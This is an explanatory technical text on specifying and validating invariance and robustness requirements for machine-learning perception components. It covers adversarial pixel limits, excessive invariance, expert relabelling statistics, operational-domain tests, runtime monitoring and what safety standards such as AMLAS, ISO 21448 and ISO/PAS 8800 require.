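Limits on pixel changes treat two pictures as equivalent if the distance between them is small, but pictures of different digits can be closer together than two pictures of the same digit. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most √20, or about 4.5. Washing out the original 3, so that black becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.8, changes all 784 pixels by 0.2, which gives a distance of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. The washed-out picture still shows a 3, but it is further from the original than the 5 is. Limiting the largest change in any one pixel can also fail. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can change some pixels from black to white, a change of 1, without affecting which digit it is, whereas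 changes of 0.4 can be enough to turn it into a different digit.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input with the same right answer as *x* is closer to *x* than every input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose a team has an aligned distance for digits. It keeps one labelled example of each digit, ten pictures in all. Given a new picture, it finds the nearest of the ten. That example must have the right label, since an example with the same answer is always closer than the other nine. The team therefore has a perfect classifier.
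2. Suppose a team has a perfect classifier. It defines the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

A team that could write down the perfect distance would therefore not need to train the component. The lemma still allows useful requirements, because engineers can manage with much less than a perfect distance. Let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that turns *x* into something with a different label. Any limit below ε\*(*x*) is safe for *x*. The thresholds based on human tolerance, described earlier, also avoid the problem, by setting a separate limit for each transformation.

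A safe limit leaves out many harmless changes. In the example above, a Euclidean limit below 4.5 excludes both the 5 and the washed-out 3, so the component may get the washed-out 3 wrong. A limit of 5.6 covers the washed-out 3, but it also requires the component to call the 5 a 3. Whichever limit a team chooses, the component may be too sensitive, too invariant, or both, unless the team finds a better way to describe harmless changes.

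### What robustness training did to the classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues also measured this trade-off in trained classifiers. The table compares an ordinary network with two robust ones. "Under attack" is the share of digits the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker searches for a pixel change that fools it. "Digit changed" is how often the classifier agrees with people on the program's pictures that people had relabelled.

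| Classifier | Under attack, ε = 0.3 | Digit changed, ε = 0.3 | Under attack, ε = 0.4 | Digit changed, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Network trained on attacked digits, ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

Only about 20 pictures qualified for the comparison at 0.3 and about 40 at 0.4, so differences of a few points mean little, but the direction is consistent. Among the networks the team trained with limits from 0 to 0.4, those with larger limits agreed with people less often.

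Smaller limits reduced the harm, but even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the changed digits. Protection against meaningless changes ends near the limit used in training, falling from 92% at 0.3 to 7% at 0.4 (second row of the table). The unwanted invariance extends beyond that limit, since a network trained at 0.2 ignored meaningful changes of 0.3 and more.

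Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped somewhat, probably because a network cannot then rely on features found only in neatly centred digits. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried training on the changed digits themselves. Their ordinary network got 80.0% of 100 handmade changed digits right, and robustness training reduced this to 57.9%. Training on both attacked and changed digits gave 71.0% on the changed digits and 79.0% on the attacked ones. This worked only when people labelled the changed digits. When an algorithm labelled them, the ordinary network's accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, an extreme case of the wrong-label problem in augmentation.

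### Larger pictures and smaller limits

People and programs constructed the altered MNIST digits on purpose, and a scanner will rarely produce a 3 with a faint 8 drawn over it. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how often the certified classifier would fail in a post office. It matters most where somebody has a reason to alter the input, or where the operational domain contains faint strokes. The digits are also simple, and Tramèr and colleagues chose them because no other vision task had classifiers robust to sizeable changes. For colour photographs, researchers usually set ε at 8/255 or 4/255, about 0.03 or 0.016, far below 0.4.

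Even a change within 8/255 can alter the correct label of a small picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best classifier on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and fooled it on 2,629. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these pictures, and 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, the classifier chose the same new label as most of the human raters, but the benchmark still marks it wrong. The team estimates that people would score about 90% on this benchmark. That estimate is rough because there were only three human raters and all of them knew the purpose of the study. The attacks also targeted a classifier that was already robust, and attacking such a classifier tends to produce changes that people can see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent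 Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) supports the finding with examples, such as a house that people took for a road after a change within 8/255, but it gives no count.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to find changes to full-size photographs that would alter what people see. At a Euclidean distance of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Random changes of that size had no effect on people's answers, and changes found with ordinary networks had almost no effect. Changes at a distance of 30 can therefore be either harmless or meaningful, as we would expect from the lemma.

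*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours each changed some pixel by 240/255 and left a recognisable rose hip, but another change of equal size produced a picture of something else. The paper replaces pixel distance with a measure of how far a change goes in each direction that eventually alters the label, as a fraction of the distance at which the label switches. A change that goes halfway in one of these directions scores at least 0.5, whatever its size in pixels. The method estimates the directions from labelled training pictures, so it can miss a meaningful change that the training set doesn't contain.

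A classifier can pass a pixel-limit test and still categorize pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four classifiers trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 4/255 and generated 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, for example over whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever. Sixty people chose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority vote of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

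The average had to be near 50%. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must choose between those answers, exactly one classifier agrees with the person. The more informative result is that none of the four classifiers stood out as closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

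### Excessive invariance without any requirement

Networks can ignore meaningful changes even when nobody has trained them to ignore anything. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often give the typical answer instead of the one the picture shows. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one edit, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and asked 16 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, to count the feature that had been edited. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the errors on edited pictures, the model gave the usual number. Warning the models that pictures might be altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

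Most components will never have to process a picture of a four-eared rabbit, but some of the edits resemble real faults. The models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% when it added one. A component that inspects furniture for missing legs would face the harder case, where a part has been removed. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small model, which gave the right count for 138 normal pictures but kept the same answer for 131 of them after an edit had made it wrong. *PARC* (2025) also found that 22 models handled a reworded question better than a change that altered the expected answer.

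### Pairing the requirement with its opposite

A team can guard against excessive invariance by pairing each invariance requirement with a sensitivity requirement, which specifies input changes that must change the output and what the new output must be. The table shows one such pair for the traffic-sign recogniser, with made-up figures.

| Part | Invariance requirement | Sensitivity requirement |
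|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Pictures of speed limit signs that a person can read | The same pictures |
| Change | Every pixel value multiplied by one factor from 0.4 to 1 | One digit replaced, so that "30" becomes "80" or "60" becomes "80", followed by the same dimming |
| Required output | The same speed limit as before | The new speed limit |
| Required rate | At least 995 of every 1,000 pairs | At least 995 of every 1,000 pairs |
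| What people have to confirm | The dimmed sign still shows the old limit | The edited sign shows the new limit |

A recogniser that answers "30" to everything scores 100% on the first requirement and fails every "30" to "80" pair on the second. The second column requires the new limit, rather than just a different answer, because a recogniser that changed its answer from "30" to "50" on such a pair would still be wrong.

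An overall accuracy requirement doesn't replace the sensitivity requirement. If nearly all the recorded signs showing 80 stand beside main roads and nearly all those showing 30 stand in towns, a recogniser could score well by using the background. Editing only the digit keeps the background the same, so the score depends only on the digit. Dimming belongs in both columns because a recogniser might read the digits in daylight but rely on the background at dusk.

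The changes should be the smallest that affect the correct answer. Replacing a speed limit sign with a stop sign alters the colour and shape of the whole picture, so almost any recogniser would detect the difference. The sign catalogue shows which signs differ least. For example, the digits 3 and 8 on speed limit signs differ by only two short strokes.

Some evaluations score both properties. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that rate how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how much rephrasing the caption changes the rating, and how often the true caption is rated higher than one with a different object, colour or number.

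As with metamorphic relations, people have to check a sample of the edited signs before counting failures, because a badly drawn digit may not show the new limit.

Writing both requirements can also expose a mistake before training starts. Suppose the team adds a rule to the first column that changing each pixel by up to 0.4 must not alter the answer. If a tester can turn a "30" into a readable "80" within that limit, the two columns require different answers for the same picture. No component can satisfy both, so the team has to lower the limit or describe the harmless changes differently.

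## How do you check that an invariance holds where the system will operate?

Testers can dim a picture of a speed limit sign, ask people whether it still shows the same limit, and then judge the recogniser's answer. This checks the invariance only for the pictures they chose. In use, the recogniser will receive pictures from other roads and other evenings, so testers also have to answer three questions about the operational domain. The table gives a method for each, with the car-park camera as the example.

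| Question | Method | Car-park camera |
|---|---|---|
| Does the transformation occur there? | Measure the change in recordings, or run a dataset test | Compare evening frames with the reference frame from full daylight |
| Does the right answer stay the same there? | Experts label transformed samples without seeing the originals | Ask people whether a vehicle is waiting in darkened frames from this entrance |
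| Does the stated range cover what occurs? | Measure fresh recordings and count those outside the range | Count the evenings on which a frame falls below the lower limit |

You can infer little about the other questions from a "yes" to one. It gets dark at the car park every evening, but darkness changes the right answer for the component that switches on the lamp. Snow on the ground doesn't change whether a vehicle is waiting, but it never appears under a roof. Requiring invariance to a transformation that never occurs (the extrinsic case) wastes effort and can reduce accuracy. Requiring it when the transformation changes the right answer does harm, and if the range is too narrow, the component will receive inputs that nobody tested.

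### Does the transformation occur?

Engineers can measure some changes directly. For brightness, they divide a frame's average pixel value by that of the reference frame. Orientation is harder, because a picture of a machine part carries no record of how far somebody turned it, and nobody can look through 100,000 pictures. The dataset test by Lawrence and colleagues finds out whether a collection has preferred orientations, and it needs no labels:

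1. Split the data into a training part and a test part, and divide each part at random into two equal halves.
2. Leave one half as it is and mark it "original". Turn each item in the other half by a random angle, for example 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and mark it "transformed".
3. Train a small neural network on the training part to tell the two marks apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.

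If every orientation is already equally common, random turns don't change the overall distribution of digits, so the network can only guess, and its accuracy is 50%. If all the digits are upright, the network can recognise any digit that is sideways or upside down as transformed. But a quarter of the transformed digits, or one eighth of all the digits, are turned by 0° and look like originals. The network does best by labelling every upright digit an original, which gives an accuracy of 87.5%.

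The general formula covers an orbit of *r* pictures. Let *θ*ᵢ be the share of the original data that shows the *i*-th picture. The best possible accuracy is

1 − ½ Σ min(1/*r*, *θ*ᵢ).

After random turning, each picture has a share of 1/*r* in the transformed half. The network gives each picture the mark under which that picture is more common, so its errors come from the smaller share. The factor of ½ comes from the equal split between the halves. For upright quarter-turned digits, *r* is 4 and the sum is ¼, which gives 87.5% again. If half of the digits were upside down, the ceiling would fall to 75%.

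The best possible accuracy is lower for a smaller orbit. A left-right flip has only two pictures in its orbit, which limits accuracy to 75%. If one scan in ten arrives mirrored, the limit is still 70%, and about 50 test scans are usually enough to distinguish a network that reaches it from guessing.

An accuracy of 50% can also mean that the network was too weak or had too little data. Lawrence and colleagues checked for this by turning a growing share of the digits at random before running the test. The accuracy stayed close to the formula's predictions throughout, including the prediction of about 69% when half of the digits are turned.

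On handwritten digits the network reached 87%, which is practically the maximum. For rotations in three dimensions the maximum is 100%, because there are infinitely many angles. The network reached 94% on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 classes, and 98% on QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules. The program that computed the shapes of the QM9 molecules aligns them by default. The degree of alignment can also differ within one collection, as in another set of molecules where the network reached 98% for aspirin and 80% for ethanol.

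Kernel-based tests can check the same thing without training a network. A kernel is a function that scores how alike two items are. The test adds the average score between two originals to the average score between two transformed items, then subtracts twice the average score between an original and a transformed item. The result is close to zero if random transformation leaves the distribution of items unchanged. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) develops this into a test with a controlled rate of false alarms. A poorly chosen kernel can make the test miss a real preference, but it does not raise that rate. The procedure works for any data with a suitable kernel, including numbers and images. Lawrence and colleagues chose a classifier instead because molecules have no obvious kernel that includes their chemistry, and because an accuracy is easier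 to interpret than a distance between distributions.

Two mistakes can spoil either kind of test. The first is to leave traces of the transformation in only half the data. Software that rotates a picture by 30° blurs it slightly and leaves blank corners, so a network can identify the rotated pictures without detecting their orientation. Engineers can avoid this by rotating the originals as well and then rotating them back. The second mistake is to test on data that differs from what the system will encounter. The common version of ModelNet40 contains shapes that researchers aligned in advance, but a robot picking parts out of a bin will find them in every orientation. A result on the aligned shapes therefore doesn't show whether the invariance holds for parts in the bin.

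### What a preferred orientation does to a network

Lawrence and colleagues also trained networks for the actual tasks, with and without random rotation of the training data. They tested each network on the original test data and on a randomly rotated copy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Digits | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rotated | Original | 98.8 | 78.1 |
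| Rotated | Original | 97.6 | 62.0 |
| Not rotated | Rotated | 40.7 | 16.9 |
| Rotated | Rotated | 97.6 | 62.4 |

Training with rotation lowered accuracy on the shapes by 16 points when the test shapes kept their usual orientation, and raised it by 45 points when they did not. A team that looks only at the original test data would drop the rotation, which would be a mistake if the objects can arrive in any orientation. The drop for digits is larger than it looks from the 40.7%, because a quarter of the rotated digits were presumably turned by 0°. If the network got 98.8% of those right, it recognised only about a fifth of the others.

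Augmentation can lower accuracy on the original data if an object's orientation helps predict its label. Lawrence and colleagues measure separately how much it helps. A small untrained network, built so that its output turns with its input, assigns an orientation to each object, and another network predicts the label from that orientation alone. They repeat this after turning all the objects at random, which removes any link between orientation and label. They then divide the error after turning by the error before, or the accuracy before by the accuracy after. A ratio near 1 means that orientation doesn't help predict the label.

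Orientation alone gave the right class for 12.5% of the shapes, compared with 8.9% after random turning, a ratio of 1.41. For three properties of the QM9 molecules, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. As a check, the researchers aligned the molecules in a smaller collection, QM7b, by the property that the network had to predict, and the ratio rose to 3.54. The measure worked poorly for digits, possibly because four orientations cannot encode ten answers. There is no established threshold above which augmentation becomes harmful.

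The molecules were strongly aligned, but rotating them during training mostly did not hurt and often helped, even on the original test data. For the dipole moment in QM7b, it cut the error from 0.100 to 0.052 atomic units. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that networks benefit from recognising small groups of atoms at any angle. When they ran the dataset test on such fragments of QM9, the accuracy was 66%, compared with 98% for whole molecules. They consider this explanation plausible but unproven.

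The network from the dataset test can also help choose the augmentation. In an experiment with 1,000 digits, the researchers used it to score each quarter turn of a digit and used only the turns it rated at least 45% likely to be original. The results were close to the better of full rotation and no rotation, whether the collection contained only upright digits, only randomly turned ones, or a mixture.

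### Does the right answer stay the same?

Lawrence and colleagues assume that the invariance is true. Their dataset test uses no labels, so it cannot detect whether a transformation changes the label. If the shoe warehouse photographed only shoes, half left and half right, and each picture had an exact mirror image in the collection, flipping a random half of the pictures would produce the same collection. The network's accuracy would then be 50%, even though every flip changes the right answer. For vans photographed on a road, the test finds a strong bias toward upright vans, although an upside-down van is still a van. Counting orientations also cannot settle whether a turned handwritten 6 is a rare 6 or a 9.

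Engineers therefore need people who know the right answers. The usual method is expert relabelling:

1. Draw inputs at random from recordings of the operational domain.
2. Transform each one, with a strength drawn at random from the stated range.
3. Mix in unaltered inputs from the same recordings.
4. Ask experts to label all of them without seeing the originals.
5. Count the transformed inputs whose new label differs from the label of the original.

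An expert who has seen the original input knows what the dark smudge beside the barrier is supposed to be, but the component will get only the smudge. Having experts label unaltered inputs as well shows how often they disagree with the original label for reasons other than the transformation. If they disagree on 2% of those inputs, about six of 300 transformed inputs would seem to have changed their label even if the transformation were harmless.

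Suppose the experts label 300 independent transformed samples and find no changed labels. If the true rate of changed labels were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% at

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single changed label raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 475 samples in all to get back to 1%.

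Even a 1% rate of changed labels may be too high. Under the car-park requirement, the component must give the same answer for at least 995 of every 1,000 pairs. If the right answer changed in ten of those pairs, a component that was always right would fail. To support the requirement, a team needs to check about 600 samples and find no changed labels, which would indicate a rate below 0.5%.

The bound applies only to the population that the team sampled. If the 300 frames come from ten videos and the frames within each video are nearly identical, the effective sample size is closer to ten, and finding no changed answers in ten samples only bounds the rate at 26%. A random sample can also miss rare inputs. If electronic signs make up 0.3% of all signs, a random sample of 300 contains none about four times in ten. Few samples fall near the limit of the allowed change. When the brightness factor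 varies evenly from 0.4 to 1, only about 25 of 300 samples lie between 0.4 and 0.45, where a changed answer is most likely, so the bound for that band alone is about 11%. Teams can take extra samples where they expect exceptions from domain knowledge, and report a separate bound for each group.

A team needs to decide in advance how to count inputs on which its experts disagree. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had two people judge whether each artificially generated picture belonged to the task, and discarded the pictures on which the two disagreed. For house numbers, this removed between 24% and 32% of the pictures, depending on the program that generated them. Discarding them suits a comparison of programs, but in a validation study it would make the result look better than it is. People tend to disagree about the pictures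 that the change has made hard to read, so a cautious team counts those as pictures whose meaning has changed.

If a team already has many labelled recordings, it can also test the label claim statistically. *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (2022) develops tests of whether the function behind noisy labelled data is invariant, and *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices* (2023) includes a test that requires a known limit on how fast the right answer can vary. For example, suppose engineers want to know whether the noise from a wind turbine depends on the compass direction. They have readings from 200 metres to the north and roughly 200 metres to the east. Turning the northern position by 90° around the turbine puts it 3 metres from the eastern one. If the noise changes by at most 0.1 decibels per metre, the two readings should differ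 by no more than 0.3 decibels plus measurement error. The engineers repeat this for many pairs and count the differences that exceed the limit. If there are more than measurement error can explain, the noise depends on direction. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) uses kernels to test for symmetry in how one variable depends on another.

These tests need pairs of recorded inputs in which transforming one gives something close to the other. Such pairs can realistically be found for positions around a turbine. Photographs hardly ever provide them, because the nearest match to a mirrored street is a photograph of a different street, so the experts usually have to check the invariance for image components.

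### Does the range cover what occurs?

A range derived from last year's recordings will always fit those recordings, so the team needs to check it against recordings that weren't used to set it. For the car park, it could record 60 more evenings, measure the darkest frame of each, and count how many fall below the lower limit. The evening is the right unit because all the frames from one evening share the same lamps and weather. If none fall below the limit, the team can be 95% confident only that no more than 5% of such evenings would. If some do, the team has to extend the range or exclude those conditions from the operational domain.

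The ranges also need to be checked in combination, because changes occur together. A frame from a wet evening may have a brightness factor of 0.4 and raindrops on the lens. Each change is within its own range, but together they may hide a black car. Fresh recordings show how often changes coincide. If a third of the dark evenings are also wet, the requirement should cover the combination, and the experts should label samples with both changes.

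### Do synthetic changes resemble real ones?

Experts who relabel darkened frames are judging images altered by software. Multiplying every pixel by 0.4 darkens the whole frame evenly, whereas a real evening also brings headlights, reflections and sensor noise. A result for simulated darkness holds for the entrance only if these differences don't matter.

Studies that compare simulated and real conditions usually compare networks' scores. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* found a strong correlation between networks' average scores on simulated corruptions and their scores on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in bad conditions. The correlation was even higher for each network's worst simulated corruption, and the paper concludes that researchers don't need to collect such pictures. That may be true for ranking networks, but the correlation could be perfect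 even if every network lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in simulated fog.

A team can compare the pictures more directly by photographing the same scenes in daylight and in the evening, darkening the daylight frames with software, and training a network to distinguish these from the real evening frames. An accuracy near 50% means the network found no difference. If the accuracy is high, the team needs to check which difference the network used, since it may be a harmless one, such as the pattern of compression.

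Newer test generators change more than brightness, and they can produce realistic pictures whose correct label has changed. Riccio and Tonella ran five such programs on classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs. Each program started from pictures of a known class, the digit 5 or a pizza, and altered them until the classifier gave another answer. The researchers then asked 220 people what the pictures showed, and counted a picture as valid if people could assign it a label from the task. On average, 81% of the generated house numbers were valid, but only 38% of the valid ones still showed a 5.

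Of the house numbers produced by Sinvad, one of the programs, 90% were valid, but only 9% of those kept their label. Sinvad alters a compressed description of a picture, and a generative network trained on real examples turns the altered description into a new picture. The new picture usually looks like a house number, but not necessarily the same number. DLFuzz, which adds noise to the pixels, kept the label in 99% of the valid handwritten digits but only 50% of the valid house numbers. These figures exaggerate how often such changes alter the correct label, because the study included only pictures that the classifier had stopped calling a 5.

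Automatic filters cannot replace people in judging whether a generated image is valid. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters that compare an image with the classifier's training data, and the filters' judgments of validity matched people's 78% of the time. The filters rejected black-and-white house numbers that people could read and accepted patches that people did not recognise as any object. Even a perfect filter of this kind would miss changed labels, because an image changed from a 5 to a 1 can still resemble the training data.

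*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of generative model on five tasks with the help of 364 people. Simple models were good enough for handwritten digits. For complex photographs, diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, produced up to 80% more valid pictures with unchanged labels. The search for failures can also return pictures whose correct label has changed, because it looks for pictures where the classifier is less confident in the expected class than in some other class. A picture that has really turned into another digit meets this condition just as well as one the classifier gets wrong.

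### When the domain changes

A validation result may no longer hold when the system is used somewhere new. Suppose a company in Germany builds a component that warns drivers who are on the wrong side of the road. A mirrored picture of a German street shows left-hand traffic, which German cars never meet, so the team leaves mirrored pictures out of its requirements. Then the company starts selling the car in Britain, where left-hand traffic is normal and a picture that meant "wrong side" in Germany means "correct side". The car's pedestrian detector needs no such reversal, because it should detect people on either side of the road. The team has to check each requirement to see whether it depends on the side of the road.

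A driving policy, the software that chooses a car's next movement, can fail severely in a city it was not trained in. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on recordings of human driving in one city and simulated it in another. The policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, failed to reach its goal in 63.3% of nine-second scenes in Boston, and the policy trained in Boston failed in 57.7% of the scenes in Singapore. In one Boston scene, the Singapore policy kept to the left, drifted into the oncoming lane and caused a head-on collision after 3.6 seconds.

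The change in driving side explains only part of this. The two cities also have different road layouts and rules, and the policies were weak even without a change of city. A policy that Wang and colleagues trained on 3,200 scenes from Singapore still failed in 44.5% of the Singapore test scenes, so the move from Boston accounts for about 13 points of the 57.7% failure rate. After further training in a simulator built from the new city's map, without any human driving data from that city, the failure rates fell to 7.7% in Singapore and 13.6% in Boston.

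One way to prepare for the move is to mirror the recordings from home. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* with PilotNet, a network that steers from camera images. They trained it on either original or mirrored American recordings and tested it on Australian highways. The table gives the mean squared error of the steering angle, with its square root as a rough typical error.

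| Training | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| American recordings | 343.59 | 18.5° |
| Mirrored American recordings | 930.03 | 30.5° |
| American, then Australian recordings | 4.17 | 2.0° |
| Mirrored American, then Australian recordings | 3.51 | 1.9° |

Mirroring alone made the network worse. Mehraban and colleagues blame features that a flip reverses wrongly, such as signs, lettering and the car's position in its lane. A simpler cause may be that they flipped the pictures without reversing the steering angles, a step they do not mention. That would have taught the network to steer the wrong way in every bend, which would fit the correlation of −0.47 between its predictions and the true angles. A second network, ResNet, had a correlation of −0.55 after the same training.

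Training on mirrored recordings before local ones reduced the error by 16% for PilotNet and 7% for ResNet, but most of the overall improvement came from the 30,000 Australian frames. The errors are small partly because highways need little steering, and even the best PilotNet's predictions correlated with the true angles at only 0.44. Mirrored pictures from the old country cannot replace recordings from the new one for validation either.

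### Monitoring in operation

A domain can change without anyone at the company noticing, for example when a customer takes the car on a ferry. Monitoring compares the inputs the component receives in use with those the validation covered. Engineers have to specify the monitor while they design the system, and many find this difficult. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, most from the car and telecommunications industries. Five had trouble defining what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. Others mentioned the limited computing power in cars, and suppliers who keep the inner workings of their networks secret.

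An invariance requirement removes some of this difficulty because its range already sets a measurable limit. The car-park camera can calculate its brightness factor for every frame with very little computation and without access to the network. Suppose validation found that 1% of evenings fall below the lower limit. A monitor could raise an alarm at the fourth such evening within 100 days. If the share of dark evenings stays at 1%, the monitor raises an alarm in about 2% of 100-day periods. If the share rises to 5%, perhaps because a lamp has failed, it raises an alarm in about 74% of them.

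The dataset test can also be used to monitor orientation during operation. A network trained to distinguish German street scenes from their mirror images will classify most frames as "original" in Germany and most as "mirrored" in Britain. A satellite receiver and a list of countries that drive on the left would detect this change more cheaply and reliably. The network is more useful for changes that no map records, such as a scanner that starts mirroring its files after a software update.

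Monitors of this kind look only at inputs, so they miss a change in the right answer when the inputs stay the same. If a hospital decides that small collapsed lungs are no longer urgent, its X-rays look the same as before, but the component that sorts the queue is now wrong about some of them. The component's confidence is a poor warning sign, because a network trained to ignore an input change will stay confident when that change begins to matter. To detect such cases, the team has to keep sending random samples from operation to experts for relabelling, and repeat the relabelling whenever somebody changes the task, the equipment or the place.

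## What does a written justification contain, and what do safety standards ask for?

Teams that relabel samples and measure fresh recordings must record what they found, because the people who approve a system, or change it years later, usually did not see the work. Safety engineers put such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Current guidance mostly expects teams to justify their requirements as well as meet them, but offers little help with justifying an invariance.

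### What the guidance requires

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York publishes *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method for writing safety cases about learned components. It is voluntary guidance, not a standard. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the argument has to support two claims. The first is that the trained model satisfies its safety requirements. The second is that these requirements "are a valid development of the allocated system safety requirements", so that a component meeting them would do what the whole system needs. AMLAS therefore requires both verification and validation, with evidence for each.

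Paterson and colleagues name two common ways to validate the requirements. Domain experts can review them, or a team can simulate a system whose component obeys them exactly. A simulation can expose a false invariance. Suppose a traffic-sign recogniser were required to ignore any roll of up to 50°. The European signs for "keep right" and "turn right" are both round and blue, with arrows 45° apart, so a recogniser that met the requirement would misclassify one of them. The simulation would reveal the error only if its roads contained both signs. Neither method specifically calls for people to label transformed inputs, although a thorough review could include this.

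The worked example in the same paper, a stop-sign detector, leaves a lot for the team to fill in. The detector must score at least 0.90 for finding and locating signs, even in rain or fog (each graded "none, low, med, high"), in glare, with up to half of the sign hidden, and with minor or severe damage. Domain experts set these ranges, and the safety case has to justify the choice of features, which don't include camera roll. The example also doesn't define "high" fog as a visibility in metres or require that the sign can still be seen, so, taken literally, it covers pictures in which fog hides the sign completely.

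One of the ten practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed complained about vague wording of this type, describing an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asking what it meant. Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing learned components. One of these standards, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions in road vehicles. A component that obeys a wrong invariance requirement has not malfunctioned in that sense, because it does what its designers asked for.

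ISO 21448 (2022) addresses hazards that arise when a vehicle works as intended but the intended function is not good enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the standard's process, working from the draft. In verification, developers check that the system meets its requirements in known hazardous scenarios. In validation, they look for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate how likely the system is to meet more of them. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and update the requirements. Validation concerns the risk of the whole function, so a team could complete validation without checking whether a particular transformation leaves the right answer unchanged.

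The newer document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. ISO lists among its contents the "derivation of suitable safety requirements on the function", techniques for verification and validation, and the evidence for an assurance argument. That list covers both tasks in general terms, but it does not mention invariance or a separate check that a robustness requirement is the right one.

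The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks includes a 2021 overview of assessment methods and a 2023 part on formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Such methods help a team verify a component, but they cannot replace validation. The digit classifier, for example, had a correct proof but a false assumption about human readers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance but not yet binding rules for learned components in aviation. The second issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2024) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them under human oversight. EASA expects developers to define an operational design domain for the learned component and to use it when choosing the data. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) reports that EASA specifies properties of this domain but no format or method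 for defining it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes defining the domain through parameters of the data, whereas carmakers usually use scenarios. Parameters suit invariance requirements better because they allow a stated range for roll or brightness.

Aircraft makers also expect a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's list of planned documents gives 31 December 2026. The standard does not appear to have been published by early October 2026, so aviation teams have no final wording on robustness requirements to cite.

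### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues built it to publish a complete AMLAS safety case, with all 34 documents and data sets that the method requires. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Four robustness requirements apply to pedestrians within 50 metres.

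| Requirement | Where it came from | What it covers in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Perform as required in every situation in the operational domain | An earlier study of pedestrian detection | A rural road on a clear day, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic |
| Identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose | An example in the AMLAS guidance, narrowed to upright people | People standing, walking or running |
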